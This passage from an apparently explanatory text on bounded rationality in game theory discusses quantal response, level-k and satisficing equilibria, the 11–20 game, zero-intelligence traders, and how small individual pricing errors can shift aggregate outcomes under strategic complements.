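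Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit in a single game is no evidence for QRE unless the error distribution is restricted in advance, and that tests should compare different games while holding that distribution fixed. They did not conclude that QRE is wrong. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) developed a test of this kind that doesn't assume the logit formula or any other particular distribution.

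Goeree and colleagues replied by restricting the noisy responses. In a regular QRE, players choose every action with positive probability, their probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes them choose it more often, and they choose better actions more often than worse ones. The last condition rules out the absurd example and most other behaviour in that game. If Column plays Left more than 10% of the time, Row must favour Top, and if Row favours Top, Column must favour Right. So Top must lie between 50% and 100%, and Left between 10% and 50%, which is one fifth of all possible combinations.

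The restriction is weaker in a prisoner's dilemma, where it implies only that each player cooperates less than half the time. It is also open to dispute. Goeree and colleagues themselves consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where the player judges the last two almost exactly but the first very inaccurately. If the errors on the first option have a variance of 10, the player chooses it about a quarter of the time and almost never chooses the second, even though the second is worth more. Someone choosing between two familiar products and an unfamiliar one might well behave like this, although Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people do.

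Regular QRE still leaves many formulas to choose from, and researchers have often used logit because it is convenient. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025, revised July 2026), Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues give a better reason. They show that Nash equilibrium, logit QRE and narrower versions of the two are the only theories of play that satisfy two conditions. First, players must not choose an action with a lower expected payoff more often than one with a higher expected payoff. Second, if players face two unrelated games at once, the theory must allow them to treat each game separately.

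An older rule, under which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its payoff, fails the second condition. Given payoffs of 2 and 1, the player picks the better action two thirds of the time, so two such choices made separately are both right 4/9 of the time. But if the two are treated as a single choice among four combinations worth 4, 3, 3 and 2, the player picks the best combination only a third of the time. The logit formula gives the same probability either way, because multiplying exponentials adds the payoffs in their exponents. The theorem doesn't determine the precision, and it requires payoffs from separate games to add up.

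Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium drops the formula. Players must still choose better actions more often, but their beliefs need not be correct, as long as they rank the player's actions in the same order as the opponents' real behaviour does. In uneven matching pennies, Row could believe that Column plays Left 60% of the time when the true figure is 30%, since Top is better in both cases. The theory has no precision parameter to estimate, and it predicts a region instead of a point. In this game the region is the same fifth of all combinations that regular QRE allows. According to *S Equilibrium* (2023), the range of choices that M equilibrium permits can be unrealistically large even in simple games.

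Level-k reasoning has a similar weakness at its starting point. Goeree and Louis call its assumptions about beliefs ad hoc, and note that level 0 may choose at random or make an obvious "non-strategic" choice if there is one. In the two-firm game, a level-1 firm produces 60 if it expects its rival to produce nothing, and 45 if it expects a random output between 0 and 60. A theorist can get any level-1 output from 30 to 60 by choosing what level 0 does.

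With two firms, the output assumed for level 0 soon has little effect. Any assumption between 0 and 60 leads a level-4 firm to produce between 37.5 and 41.25. With three firms, a level-k firm can produce anything from 0 to 60 at every level, depending on that assumption. The theorist can fix level 0 in advance and keep it the same across games, as Haile and colleagues recommend for errors, but in a game like the three-firm one the prediction still depends almost entirely on the level-0 assumption.

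## Equilibrium among players who settle for good enough

Quantal response equilibrium leaves out the decision procedure, which Simon wanted theories to start from, and level-k players still compute exact best responses. Another approach defines equilibrium in terms of a simple procedure that all players use against one another.

### Trying each action once

A newcomer to a town might choose a route to work by trying each road once and keeping the one that was best. The choice depends partly on luck, since a baseball game may have blocked the best road on the day the newcomer tried it. After choosing, the newcomer becomes part of the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

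*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) defines an equilibrium for players who try every action once and then adopt the one with the highest payoff, choosing at random among ties. Play is in equilibrium when the chance that a player adopts an action this way equals the share of players who already use it, so newcomers leave the shares unchanged.

Take uneven matching pennies, and again let p be the probability of Top and r the probability of Left. When Row tries Top, it pays 9 if Column happens to play Left and 0 otherwise. When Row tries Bottom, on a separate occasion, it pays 1 if Column happens to play Right and 0 otherwise. Row adopts Top if it paid 9, and half the time if both trials paid nothing, so

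p = r + ½ × r × (1 − r).

Column adopts Left if only Left paid, and half the time if both actions paid or neither did. This gives

r = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p.

Combining the equations gives p² + 3p − 2 = 0. Row plays Top about 56% of the time and Column plays Left about 44%, compared with 50% and 10% in exact equilibrium.

Any prize above 1 for Row, whether 1.01 or 900, would give the same result as 9, because Row tries each action once and learns only which gave the higher payoff. In exact equilibrium Column responds to the size of the prize, and in a quantal response equilibrium both players do. By ignoring the size of the prize, Row earns only about 2.46 on average, but could earn 3.95 by always playing Top.

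Players who try each action several times and compare the totals learn more:

| Trials of each action | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 60% | 35% |
| 5 | 64% | 19% |
| No limit (exact equilibrium) | 50% | 10% |

Osborne and Rubinstein prove that if a symmetric game has only one Nash equilibrium, play approaches it as the number of trials grows, and the same reasoning applies here. But the approach need not be steady. Row moves away from the exact 50% at first, because a single win of 9 is more than Bottom can yield in five trials.

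More trials can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose two players each choose A or B. A player gets nothing if the opponent chooses A. Otherwise, choosing A earns 2 and choosing B earns 1. Players who try each action once before deciding choose A 59% of the time and earn 0.66 on average. As the number of trials grows, they learn that A is never worse than B, so they all end up choosing it and earn nothing.

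In another of the paper's examples, two people own two books each. Each values their own books at 1 and the other person's at 3, and both decide at the same time how many to give away. Keeping both is better whatever the other person does, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody gives anything and each ends up with 2. The trial procedure has a second equilibrium, in which 28% of people give one book and 20% give both. Someone might get 6 by giving both books when their partner also gives both, get 2 by keeping both when their partner gives none, and conclude that giving is better. People in this equilibrium end up with about 3.4 on average.

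These people fail to see that what they received didn't depend on what they gave. That is believable of someone who knows little more than a list of their own actions, which is all the procedure requires, but less so of someone who has read the rules. Osborne and Rubinstein accept this limit for a game in which players take turns, saying the procedure makes sense there only if both players fail to understand the game's structure. The procedure also doesn't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a game with two actions, players who try each action once never play an action that is always worse in equilibrium.

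### Choosing among the top few

Osborne and Rubinstein's players use a simple procedure, but they still take the best result they find. Pradelski and Tarbush have proposed a concept closer to satisficing, called satisficing equilibrium, in which each player uses one of their top k actions against what the others are doing, and nobody randomises. An action is in the top k if fewer than k of the player's other actions would give a strictly higher payoff. k can differ between players, and when it is 1 for everyone, the definition reduces to pure Nash equilibrium.

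The definition does not mention a procedure, but many procedures satisfy it. Suppose a player considers at least nine of ten available actions and picks the best of those. At most one action remains unconsidered, so at most one can be better than the player's choice, which must be first or second best. *Good Enough* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2018) states the general rule that a player who considers at least n of m options and picks the best of them always chooses one of the top m − n + 1.

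Simon's model leads to the same class of behaviour. A car buyer with a ranking of models may visit dealers until one has a car that ranks high enough. The buyer's aspiration level may rise or fall during the search. An observer usually cannot see the level or the order of the visits, but can still conclude that the chosen car ranks no lower than the lowest level the buyer might have accepted.

This generality is useful because a theorist doesn't need to know which procedure a player follows. But k rises quickly as players consider fewer actions. A player who considers only five of ten actions is guaranteed only one of the six best.

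Pradelski and Tarbush also derive satisficing equilibrium from three requirements. First, a person choosing alone picks one of their top k options. Second, if a combination of actions is a solution and some players' actions are then fixed, the remaining players' actions are a solution of the smaller game. Third, a combination that is a solution in every such smaller game is a solution of the whole game. Satisficing equilibrium is the only theory that meets all three. Changing the first requirement so that a person choosing alone always picks the best option gives Nash equilibrium.

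### How much the concept rules out

In games where each player has only two actions, a theory that permits second-best actions permits every combination of actions. Uneven matching pennies, for example, has no satisficing equilibrium if k is 1, while every combination is one if k is 2.

The theory rules out a larger share of outcomes when players have more actions. In a game with two players and ten actions each, there are 100 combinations. If the payoffs are random, on average one of these is a pure Nash equilibrium and four are satisficing equilibria with k = 2. The share of combinations that qualify falls as the number of players rises, even if players only avoid their worst action. With 100 players and ten actions each, only about 0.003% of combinations qualify on average, because all 100 players must avoid their worst action at once. That still leaves an average of 9^100 combinations.

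Only about 63% of large random games have a pure Nash equilibrium. Pradelski and Tarbush show that almost every large random game has a combination of actions in which at most one player uses a second-best action and everyone else plays a best response. A random game has on average one pure Nash equilibrium and, for each player, one combination in which only that player uses a second-best action. With n players, this makes an average of n + 1 such combinations, and the chance that a game has none is roughly e^−(n+1), which quickly becomes negligible as n grows. The result depends on being able to choose which player uses the second-best action after seeing the game. If that player must be named beforehand, only about 86% of games have such a combination.

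Some two-player games with ten actions each have no satisficing equilibrium, even if both players accept any of their top five actions. If they accept any of their top six, one always exists, because each player rejects only 40 of the 100 combinations of actions, which leaves at least 20 that satisfy both. In some games with ten players and ten actions each, every combination has at least one player choosing their worst action given what the others do.

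Real games are not drawn at random, and some types are guaranteed to have a satisficing equilibrium. Suppose a single ranking of all the outcomes nearly matches every player's preferences over their own actions, placing no action k or more places too high. The outcome at the top of that ranking is then a satisficing equilibrium. Potential games, such as commuters choosing routes, are those in which the match is exact.

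Players can also reach these equilibria by adjusting. Suppose each player reviews their choice from time to time, keeping it if nothing has changed since the last review and otherwise picking at random from their top k responses to what the others are now doing. Pradelski and Tarbush show that for any k of at least 2, this process eventually settles in a satisficing equilibrium in almost every game with many players and a limited number of actions, wherever it starts. With k = 1, it could never settle in the 37% of games that have no pure Nash equilibrium. The theorem puts no limit on how long settling takes, and the search can be very hard in the worst case. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Avoiding the Worst* that even finding a combination in which nobody plays their worst action is as hard as finding a pure Nash equilibrium.

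### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to show how many steps ahead people think. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The best response to a request of 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best response is 20. The best responses form a cycle, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play the game once. The table compares their requests with the game's only symmetric mixed equilibrium.

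| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium (%)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| **Students (%)** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

In equilibrium, half of all requests would be 15 or 16, but only 7% were. Instead, 80% of the students asked for 17 or more.

Satisficing equilibrium also points to high numbers. If both players ask for 20, each receives 20, and the only request that would pay more is 19. Both are therefore at second best. If one asks for 19 and the other for 20, the first is at best response and the second is again at second best, because against 19 only 18 pays more than 20. No other pair satisfies both players if k is 2. Larger values of k add pairs a little further down:

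| k | Range of requests | Satisficing equilibria out of 100 pairs | Share of student pairs if matched at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 19–20 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 18–20 | 8 | 14% |
| 4 | 17–20 | 15 | 54% |

The prediction for k = 2 gets the direction right, but the students' requests were not as close to 20 as it requires. Only 18% of them asked for 19 or 20, and two students matched at random would form one of the three predicted pairs slightly less often than two people picking numbers at random. The theory fits well only if k is 4, and it gave no reason to expect 4 before the experiment.

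The explanations that students wrote after playing fit a different theory. Nearly all of those who asked for 18 or 19, and about three quarters of those who asked for 17, described step-by-step (level-k) reasoning that started from the idea that others would ask for 20. One step gives 19, two give 18 and three give 17, and almost nobody described a fourth. This evidence suggests that most students were trying to best-respond but stopped reasoning early, though a theory of outcomes need not match what people say they were thinking.

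A variant of the game supports the same reading. In it, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. This leaves every ranking of responses unchanged, so the satisficing equilibria stay the same, and the mixed equilibrium does too. But 47% of the 72 students who played this version asked for 19, compared with 12% in the original. Arad and Rubinstein attribute this to 20 becoming a more prominent starting point, so that more people expected others to choose 20 and responded by asking for 19.

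Epsilon-equilibrium leads to the other end of the scale, where requests are lowest. At (20, 20), each player could gain 19 by asking for 19 instead. In most pairs, at least one player could gain 18 or more by switching, because undercutting pays so well. The exceptions are at the bottom, because nobody can undercut a request of 11. If one player asks for 11 and the other for 12, the first receives 31 and cannot do better, and the second could gain only 8 by switching to 20. Any pure epsilon-equilibrium therefore requires a tolerance of at least 8. A tolerance of 8 permits only this pair, in either order, and a tolerance of 9 adds (11, 11). Only 4% of the students asked for 11, and none asked for 12.

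The two concepts differ because one counts the better actions and the other measures how much better the best one is. At (20, 20), only one action is better, but it is much better.

Satisficing equilibrium and epsilon-equilibrium can also select the same outcome. In the Halving game, which Pradelski and Tarbush designed, two players each ask for 1 to 10 marbles and normally get what they ask for. A player who asks for half of the other's request, rounded down, gets 11 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who asks for more than 5 when the other asks for 1 gets only 4. This game has no pure Nash equilibrium either. At (10, 10), each player's only better request is 5, which yields 11 marbles instead of 10. The pair is therefore both a satisficing equilibrium with k = 2 and a pure epsilon-equilibrium with a tolerance of 1, and it is the only one of either kind.

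Level-k reasoning predicts the opposite in the Halving game. The best response to 10 is 5, the best response to 5 is 2, the best response to 2 is 1, and the best response to 1 is 5 again. Whatever level 0 does, players of level 2 or above ask for 5 marbles or fewer. An experiment with this game could distinguish between the two theories much more clearly than one with the 11–20 game, where both favour high numbers.

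### Why stay at second best?

The most obvious objection to satisficing equilibrium is that it ignores how much a player loses by choosing a worse action. It treats the 19 shekels forgone at (20, 20) like the one dollar forgone in the economist Kaushik Basu's traveller's dilemma. In that game, two players each name an amount from $2 to $100. Both receive the lower amount, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. If the amounts are equal, both receive that amount. Naming a dollar less than the other player earns a dollar more than matching them, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $2. With k = 2, every pair of equal amounts is a satisficing equilibrium. These pairs include the high amounts that people mostly name in experiments, but the concept does not favour them over (3, 3). Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that predicting play in such games would also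 require a theory of which equilibrium people select.

Ranks also depend on how finely one divides the actions. In the quantity game, suppose a firm's rival makes 40 units. If the firm can choose any whole number of units, its second-best choices are 39 and 41, each of which lowers its profit by 1. If it can choose only multiples of ten, its second-best choices are 30 and 50, each of which lowers its profit by 100. The theory assigns the same k to a firm that settles for second best in either case.

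One defence is that an economist who sees only choices can't measure how much worse one option is than another. Barberà and colleagues consider a person who accepts any option worth at least the average of the options on the menu. This rule depends on how much each option is worth, not just on the ranking. Yet if the economist doesn't know those values, the choices the rule can produce are exactly those of someone who merely avoids the worst option. The defence is a good one for field data, but it does not help in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs.

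A second objection is that a player at second best has a reason to move. Pradelski and Tarbush give several reasons the player might stay. The player may have stopped searching at a satisfactory action, or may never have considered the better one. In the 11–20 game, working through an endless cycle of undercutting may seem too complicated. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes have good reasons not to take the best option for themselves, and reluctance to undercut somebody else could be one. Pradelski and Tarbush also suggest a test in which all the players announce their actions at once. If each judges their own action to be good enough, nobody would want to reconsider.

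Limited attention is the weakest of these reasons. A player who considers nine of the ten actions always picks one of the two best, but stays at (20, 20) only if the overlooked action is 19. If the overlooked action is random, that happens one time in ten. The player is also unlikely to keep overlooking 19 after seeing what the other player asked for. Reluctance to undercut lasts longer, although undercutting in the 11–20 game takes nothing away from the other player.

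The third difficulty is choosing k. Barberà and colleagues expect the researcher to fix it before testing the theory, since a large enough k is consistent with any behaviour. Their test works even if the researcher doesn't know the person's preferences. The researcher starts a ranking by putting the options the person never chose at the bottom. The researcher then places just above them any options that, whenever they were chosen, had enough already-ranked options on the menu to count as top-k choices, and repeats this step until no more options can be placed. Some ranking fits the data if and only if every option has been placed. If k is 2, for example, and somebody facing the same three options picks each of them at different times, the theory fails, because one of the three must be their worst. The test is quick to run, but checking whether somebody always chooses exactly the second-best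 option would, surprisingly, be far harder.

Pradelski and Tarbush extend the test to games and show how to find the smallest k for each player that fits a set of observations. A player's ranking can change with the others' actions, so the test has to treat each combination of those actions separately. It can reject the theory only if the researcher has seen the player respond several times to the same combination, preferably with different actions available. The method measures k, but Pradelski and Tarbush leave the question of what determines it to future work.

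Simon's original model used a target rather than a rank, as with his house seller, who had a price in mind. Engineers who design wireless networks have used a concept closer to Simon's, called satisfaction equilibrium, in which each player has a target and play is in equilibrium when everyone meets theirs. A radio transmitter, for example, may need a certain quality of connection and gain nothing from exceeding it. In the 11–20 game, if both players want at least 20 shekels, the pairs that satisfy them are (20, 20), (19, 20) and (20, 19), the same three as before. If both want at least 21, no pair satisfies them, because each would have to undercut the other.

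## Whether small individual errors change the overall outcome

Players depart from optimal play when they settle for second best, misjudge payoffs or stop reasoning early. An economist predicting a market's average price can ignore these errors if they hardly move the average, and many economists have argued that this is usually the case.

### The case for keeping the exact model

The American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this argument in 1953. Expert billiard players don't solve the equations that govern the balls. But assuming they do gives good predictions of their shots, because someone whose shots were often far from the solution wouldn't be an expert. Friedman thought firms likewise behave as if they had calculated their most profitable choice. A firm may set its prices by habit, but firms with profitable habits grow, while the others lose money and shrink.

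Two other arguments support the exact model. People can learn, and Artinger and colleagues report that people with experience come close to the optimal rule for when to stop searching. Errors can also cancel out. If 100 firms each make 5 units too many or too few at random, their average output is typically off by only about half a unit.

Friedman thought it important to specify where a simplified model works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum, for example, is accurate for a compact ball dropped from a roof but useless for a feather. The same question of where a model works applies to exact play.

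### Traders who bid at random

Double auctions seem to need almost no rationality from traders to be efficient. In a double auction, buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price cross. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders with programs that made random offers, restricted only so that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to them and no seller could accept less than it cost. The programs still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

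A small example shows why random offers do so well. One buyer values the good at 100 and another at 60, while one seller has a cost of 20 and another a cost of 80. The largest possible gain is 80, which the traders get if the first buyer buys from the first seller and the other two don't trade. The worst outcome pairs the first buyer with the second seller, for a gain of 20, and the second buyer with the first seller, for a gain of 40. The total is then 60, or 75% of the maximum.

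Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, and each buyer bids a random amount between zero and their value while each seller asks a random amount between their cost and 100. The best trade is the most likely to happen first, because the buyer with the highest value tends to bid the most and the seller with the lowest cost tends to ask the least. It happens first 60% of the time, and on average the traders get 90% of the possible gain.

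Gjerstad and Shachat's first objection, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, is that trading can be efficient even when prices are far from equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium price lies between 60 and 80, since only the first buyer and the first seller want to trade at such a price. But if these two bid and ask at random, they can make the same trade at any price from 20 to 100. In Gjerstad and Shachat's simulations of random traders, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period had a median of 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. For programs that used past trades to learn which offers others would accept, and then chose the most profitable one, the median was 1.74.

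Second, Gode and Sunder treat the limit on bids as one of the market's rules. An auctioneer can stop buyers from bidding money they don't have, but can't stop a buyer who has 500 from bidding 80 for something worth 60 to them, because the auctioneer doesn't know that value. The limit is really an assumption that traders never accept a loss. The programs that Gode and Sunder ran without it were much less efficient.

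The auction's rules also affect efficiency. In Gode and Sunder's version, every trade cancels all outstanding offers, so the programs keep drawing new ones. LiCalzi and colleagues found that efficiency can be high without cancelling all of them, but that it depends on how often traders draw new offers.

Traders who merely avoid losses can divide up goods well in this kind of market, but they need to learn something before prices settle. Individual errors also do less damage in the auction than in many games, because a trader's mistake uses up one opportunity and doesn't give the others a reason to make the same mistake.

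### A small loss and a large change in employment

In 1985, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that errors can be negligible for the people who make them and still matter for the economy. They called behaviour near-rational if the loss it causes is second-order, meaning proportional to the square of the change a player fails to respond to. This is why a small tolerance permitted much larger shifts in output in the two-firm quantity game.

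In Akerlof and Yellen's model, each firm sells a slightly different product and sets its own price. It also pays a wage high enough to make its staff work hard, which leaves some people unemployed. If the money supply rises and every firm raises its prices and wages in proportion, output and employment stay the same. Akerlof and Yellen instead supposed that some firms keep their old prices and wages for a while.

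One calculation assumes that a quarter of firms keep their old prices. It uses an output elasticity of 0.5 (1% more labour produces 0.5% more output) and a demand elasticity of 5 (a firm sells 5% less if it raises its price by 1% relative to others). When employment changes by 5%, the firms that kept their old prices lose only 0.46% of their profit.

To get a 5% rise in employment, the money supply has to rise by about 3.3%. The steps are as follows.

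1. With these elasticities, a firm's best price rises by five sixths of the rise in the average price plus one sixth of the rise in the money supply.
2. A quarter of prices don't move, which holds down the average, so the other firms raise their prices by only about 1.5%. The average price rises by about 1.1%.
3. The money supply has risen faster than prices, so people can buy about 2.2% more.
4. Many of them buy from the firms that are now relatively cheap. Those firms sell about 8% more and need about 18% more workers, while the other firms need less than 1% more. On average, employment rises by 5%.

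The table compares the two kinds of firm after the change. Amounts are in constant purchasing power, with the adjusting firm's revenue set at 100.

| | Firm that adjusts | Firm that keeps its old price |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | 100 | 106.0 |
| **Wage bill** | 40 | 46.3 |
| **Profit** | 60 | 59.7 |

The second firm earns 6.0 more in revenue but pays 6.3 more in wages. Its profit is almost unchanged because its price is only 1.5% below the best one, and profit is flat near its peak. The effect on employment is first-order, meaning it is roughly proportional to the change in the money supply. If the change were large enough to raise employment by 10%, the firm would lose about 1.7% of its profit, nearly four times as much as before.

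The small loss from not adjusting weakens Friedman's argument that competition eliminates bad habits. Suppose firms grow by reinvesting their profits, and those that adjust grow by 5% a year. Those that don't would grow by about 4.98%, so competition would take a very long time to remove them.

Akerlof and Yellen suspected that the result didn't depend on firms setting their own prices or on high wages. Jones and Stock confirmed this in *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1987) for a competitive market, where firms take prices and wages as given. Some of their firms hire the number of workers that maximises profit, while others follow a rule of thumb and hire enough to meet demand. Jones and Stock defend the rule as easy to follow and link it to Simon's idea of procedural rationality.

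Suppose one firm maximises profit, another follows a rule, and each produces 20 × √L with L workers. At a wage of 1, both hire 100 workers, which maximises their profits. If demand rises, the rule-following firm hires more, which pushes up the wage. If 204 people work at a wage of 1.02, the rule-following firm employs 108 of them. The profit-maximising firm cuts back to about 96, which offsets about half of the rule-following firm's expansion. Total employment is 2% higher and output about 1% higher, but the rule-following firm earns only 0.35% less than it could at that wage.

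Jones and Stock also built a version in which demand keeps changing. They called a rule near-rational if its average loss over time was second-order, even if the loss was larger in some periods. In their simulations, wages, output and employment moved together much as they do in real economies.

### When being slightly wrong costs a lot

These results need a smooth peak in profit. Suppose two shops sell an identical product that costs them nothing, and 100 customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Both charge 10, so they share the customers and earn 500 each. If one cuts its price by 1% and the other stays at 10, the second shop loses all its customers. That small failure to adjust eliminates its whole profit, so the two prices can't drift apart.

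The loss can also be proportional to the error instead of its square. A factory that pays 9 for each missing unit loses 9 if it is 1 unit short and 90 if it is 10 short. An agent that accepts only small losses can then make only small errors, because the largest error it can make is proportional to the loss it accepts, not to the square root of that loss.

Even with a smooth peak, the argument assumes that the firm started at that peak. If the money supply in Akerlof and Yellen's example rose by another 3.3% in each of the next two years, and the same quarter of firms still kept their old prices, their loss would grow from 0.46% of profit to about 4.7%. Friedman's argument is stronger for errors that build up this way, because firms have more reason to notice them and competition is more likely to remove the firms that make them.

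### Whether others follow an error or offset it

Step 2 of Akerlof and Yellen's example explains much of the effect on employment. The firms that adjust their prices are fully rational, but they raise them by less than half as much as the money supply rose, because each firm's best price depends on what the others charge. Prices in the model are strategic complements, meaning that when other firms charge more, each firm wants to charge more too. In Jones and Stock's market, hiring is a strategic substitute. When one firm hires more, the wage rises and the other wants to hire fewer.

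In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), Haltiwanger and Waldman studied economies in which some people form expectations well and others naively. They found that under strategic complements the naive group has a disproportionately large effect on the economy.

Suppose that the equilibrium price falls from 18 to 6, and that a quarter of players stay at 18. The others predict the average price correctly and respond to it. When the average is 10 above the new equilibrium, they choose a price 8 above the equilibrium if their response strength is 0.8, and 8 below it if their response strength is −0.8.

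Let n be the share of players who stay put, s the strength of the response, and A the share of the fall that the average has yet to make. The players who stay put still have the whole fall to make, and the others have s × A of it, so

A = n + (1 − n) × s × A,

which gives A = n/(1 − (1 − n) × s).

The last column below shows the loss to a player who stays at 18. As in the two-firm quantity game, the loss is the square of the distance between 18 and the player's best response.

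| | Price of those who adjust | Average price | Share of the fall still to make | Loss of those who stay at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements (strength 0.8)** | 12 | 13.5 | 62.5% | 36 |
| **No interaction (0)** | 6 | 9 | 25% | 144 |
| **Substitutes (−0.8)** | 4.5 | 7.9 | 15.6% | 182 |

When actions are strategic complements, the rational players stay close to the ones who don't adjust. If a quarter of players don't adjust, the average stays more than half the original distance from the new equilibrium, and if only 5% don't, 21% of that distance remains. When actions are strategic substitutes, the rational players overshoot the equilibrium and offset part of the error.

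The strategic complementarity that magnifies the effect of an error on the average also reduces the loss to the players who make it. Players who stay at 18 lose only a quarter as much as they would if each player's best price did not depend on the others' prices. This weakens the defence of the exact model, because people have the least reason to learn, and competition is least likely to remove them, where their errors affect the average most.

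Akerlof and Yellen's example fits the same formula. Its firms respond to the average price with a strength of five sixths, so when a quarter of them keep their prices unchanged, the average price rises only a third as much as it would if every firm adjusted.

In *Bounded Rationality and Strategic Complementarity in a Macroeconomic Model*, Bomfim and Diebold (1996) started with a classical model in which government policy doesn't affect output if people form their expectations rationally. Small departures from rational expectations changed this result only slightly on their own, but had much larger effects when the model also included strategic complements. Policy could then affect output, and changes in output persisted.

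The arithmetic so far assumes that the rational players know how many others won't adjust. Complements also slow down a group with no stubborn players if everyone reasons only a few steps ahead. If level-k players start from the guess that everyone will stay at the old price, and the strength of the complements is 0.8, level-1 players still have 80% of the price fall to make, level-2 players 64%, level-3 players 51% and level-4 players 41%. If the four levels are equally common, the average price still has 59% of the fall to make.

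With a strength of −0.8, each level's error is as large as in the first group, but the errors alternate in direction. Level 1 overshoots by 80%, level 2 falls short by 64%, level 3 overshoots by 51% and level 4 falls short by 41%. In a group with equal numbers of each level, these errors mostly cancel, and the average overshoots by only about 7%.

### Experiments on prices after a cut in the money supply

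*Does Money Illusion Matter?* (Fehr and Tyran, 2001) tested in the laboratory whether small individual errors change the overall outcome. Groups of four players acted as firms and repeatedly chose prices from 1 to 30. The experimenters then told everyone that they would cut the money supply by two thirds, and did so. The average equilibrium price fell from 18 to 6. All prices should have fallen together, so the players' real payoffs in equilibrium need not have changed.

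The experimenters showed some players their real payoffs and others their nominal payoffs, which the players had to divide by the price level to learn what they were worth. A real payoff of 20 would appear as 360 at a price level of 18 and as 120 at a price level of 6. People who judge payoffs by their nominal value have what economists call money illusion, and are drawn to high prices.

To measure this error in individuals, Fehr and Tyran also had people play against computers whose responses they knew, and these people made only small errors. But when four people played each other with nominal payoffs, prices stayed well above the new equilibrium for a long time. A player who suspected that the others would be slow to cut prices had a good reason to be slow too.

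When the money supply rose instead, prices adjusted with much less delay. Nominal payoffs are larger at higher prices, so money illusion pulls players toward the new equilibrium after a rise and away from it after a cut. Because money illusion moves everyone the same way, these errors wouldn't average out in a larger group.

Petersen and Winn (2014), in a comment also titled *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, ran new experiments based on this design and disputed the explanation. They found no evidence that people chose a high nominal payoff over a high real one. Players did use nominal payoffs to choose among prices with equally high real payoffs, which made the task simpler. Petersen and Winn attribute most of the delay to the difficulty of the task and give money illusion a minor role. They find that the length of the delay depends mainly on how each player's best price changes with the other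 players' prices.

Fehr and Tyran (2014) replied that both sets of data show an important role for money illusion, which works through players' expectations of each other. The two sides disagree about what the small individual error is, but they agree that prices adjust slowly. Neither explanation requires players to make large mistakes.

The evidence on substitutes is more directly relevant to whether errors spread. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2008) compared groups whose prices were complements with groups whose prices were substitutes. Prices reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly under substitutes but adjusted very slowly under complements, and the delay had relatively large real effects.

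Fehr and Tyran traced the difference to players' expectations, which were considerably more rational under substitutes. There, players looked ahead and readily changed their price forecasts. Under complements, they based their forecasts on past prices and changed them slowly. Haltiwanger and Waldman's mechanism treats the share of naive players as fixed, but in the experiment the type of game affected how naive people were.

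One possible reason is that bad forecasts are harder to notice under complements. Suppose everyone expects the average price to stay at 18. With a strength of 0.8, they all choose 15.6, so the forecast is only 2.4 too high. With a strength of −0.8, they want to go far below 6 and end up at the minimum price of 1, so the forecast is 17 too high. A player who sees an error that large has a strong reason to reconsider.

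A later experiment suggests that the 2008 comparison overstated the difference. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018) argues that the payoff tables for the two kinds of game made different prices stand out. Changing those focal points reduced the gap in the first adjustment after the cut by 59%. The remaining gap seemed to arise because players saw fewer prices as worth considering under substitutes. The size of the effect may differ in real markets, since the players in these experiments were in small groups and chose from a printed table of payoffs.

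### How much tolerance keeps a market at the old price

The shape of the payoffs, the direction of the errors and how players respond to each other all affect the outcome. To combine these factors in one calculation, suppose all the players stay at 18 when the equilibrium falls to 6, and each player's loss is again the square of the distance from their best response. The table shows how large a loss each player must tolerate for staying at 18 to be an epsilon-equilibrium.

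| Strength of the response | Best price if everyone else stays at 18 | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 15.6 | 5.76 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| 0 | 6 | 144 |
| −0.8 | −3.6 | 467 |

The last row ignores the minimum price of 1. At a strength of 0.95, players who accept a loss of 0.36 can leave the whole market at three times its equilibrium price. At −0.8, they would have to accept a loss more than a thousand times as large to have the same effect.

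When the strength is exactly 1, everyone wants to match the average. Any common price, including the old one, is then an exact equilibrium, so players need no tolerance to stay at the old price. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a game of this kind. An exact theory can't determine which outcome the players will reach, and a few people's habits may decide it.

The calculation also assumes that the error is shared. If half the players were 3 above the equilibrium and half were 3 below, the average would be right, and each would lose 9 at any strength. Economists can therefore rely on the exact model when people's errors are unrelated, or when others gain by offsetting them. The model is much less reliable when the same event misleads everyone and each player wants to stay close to the rest, as when firms have to cut their prices together.

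## Whether an approximate equilibrium is easier to find

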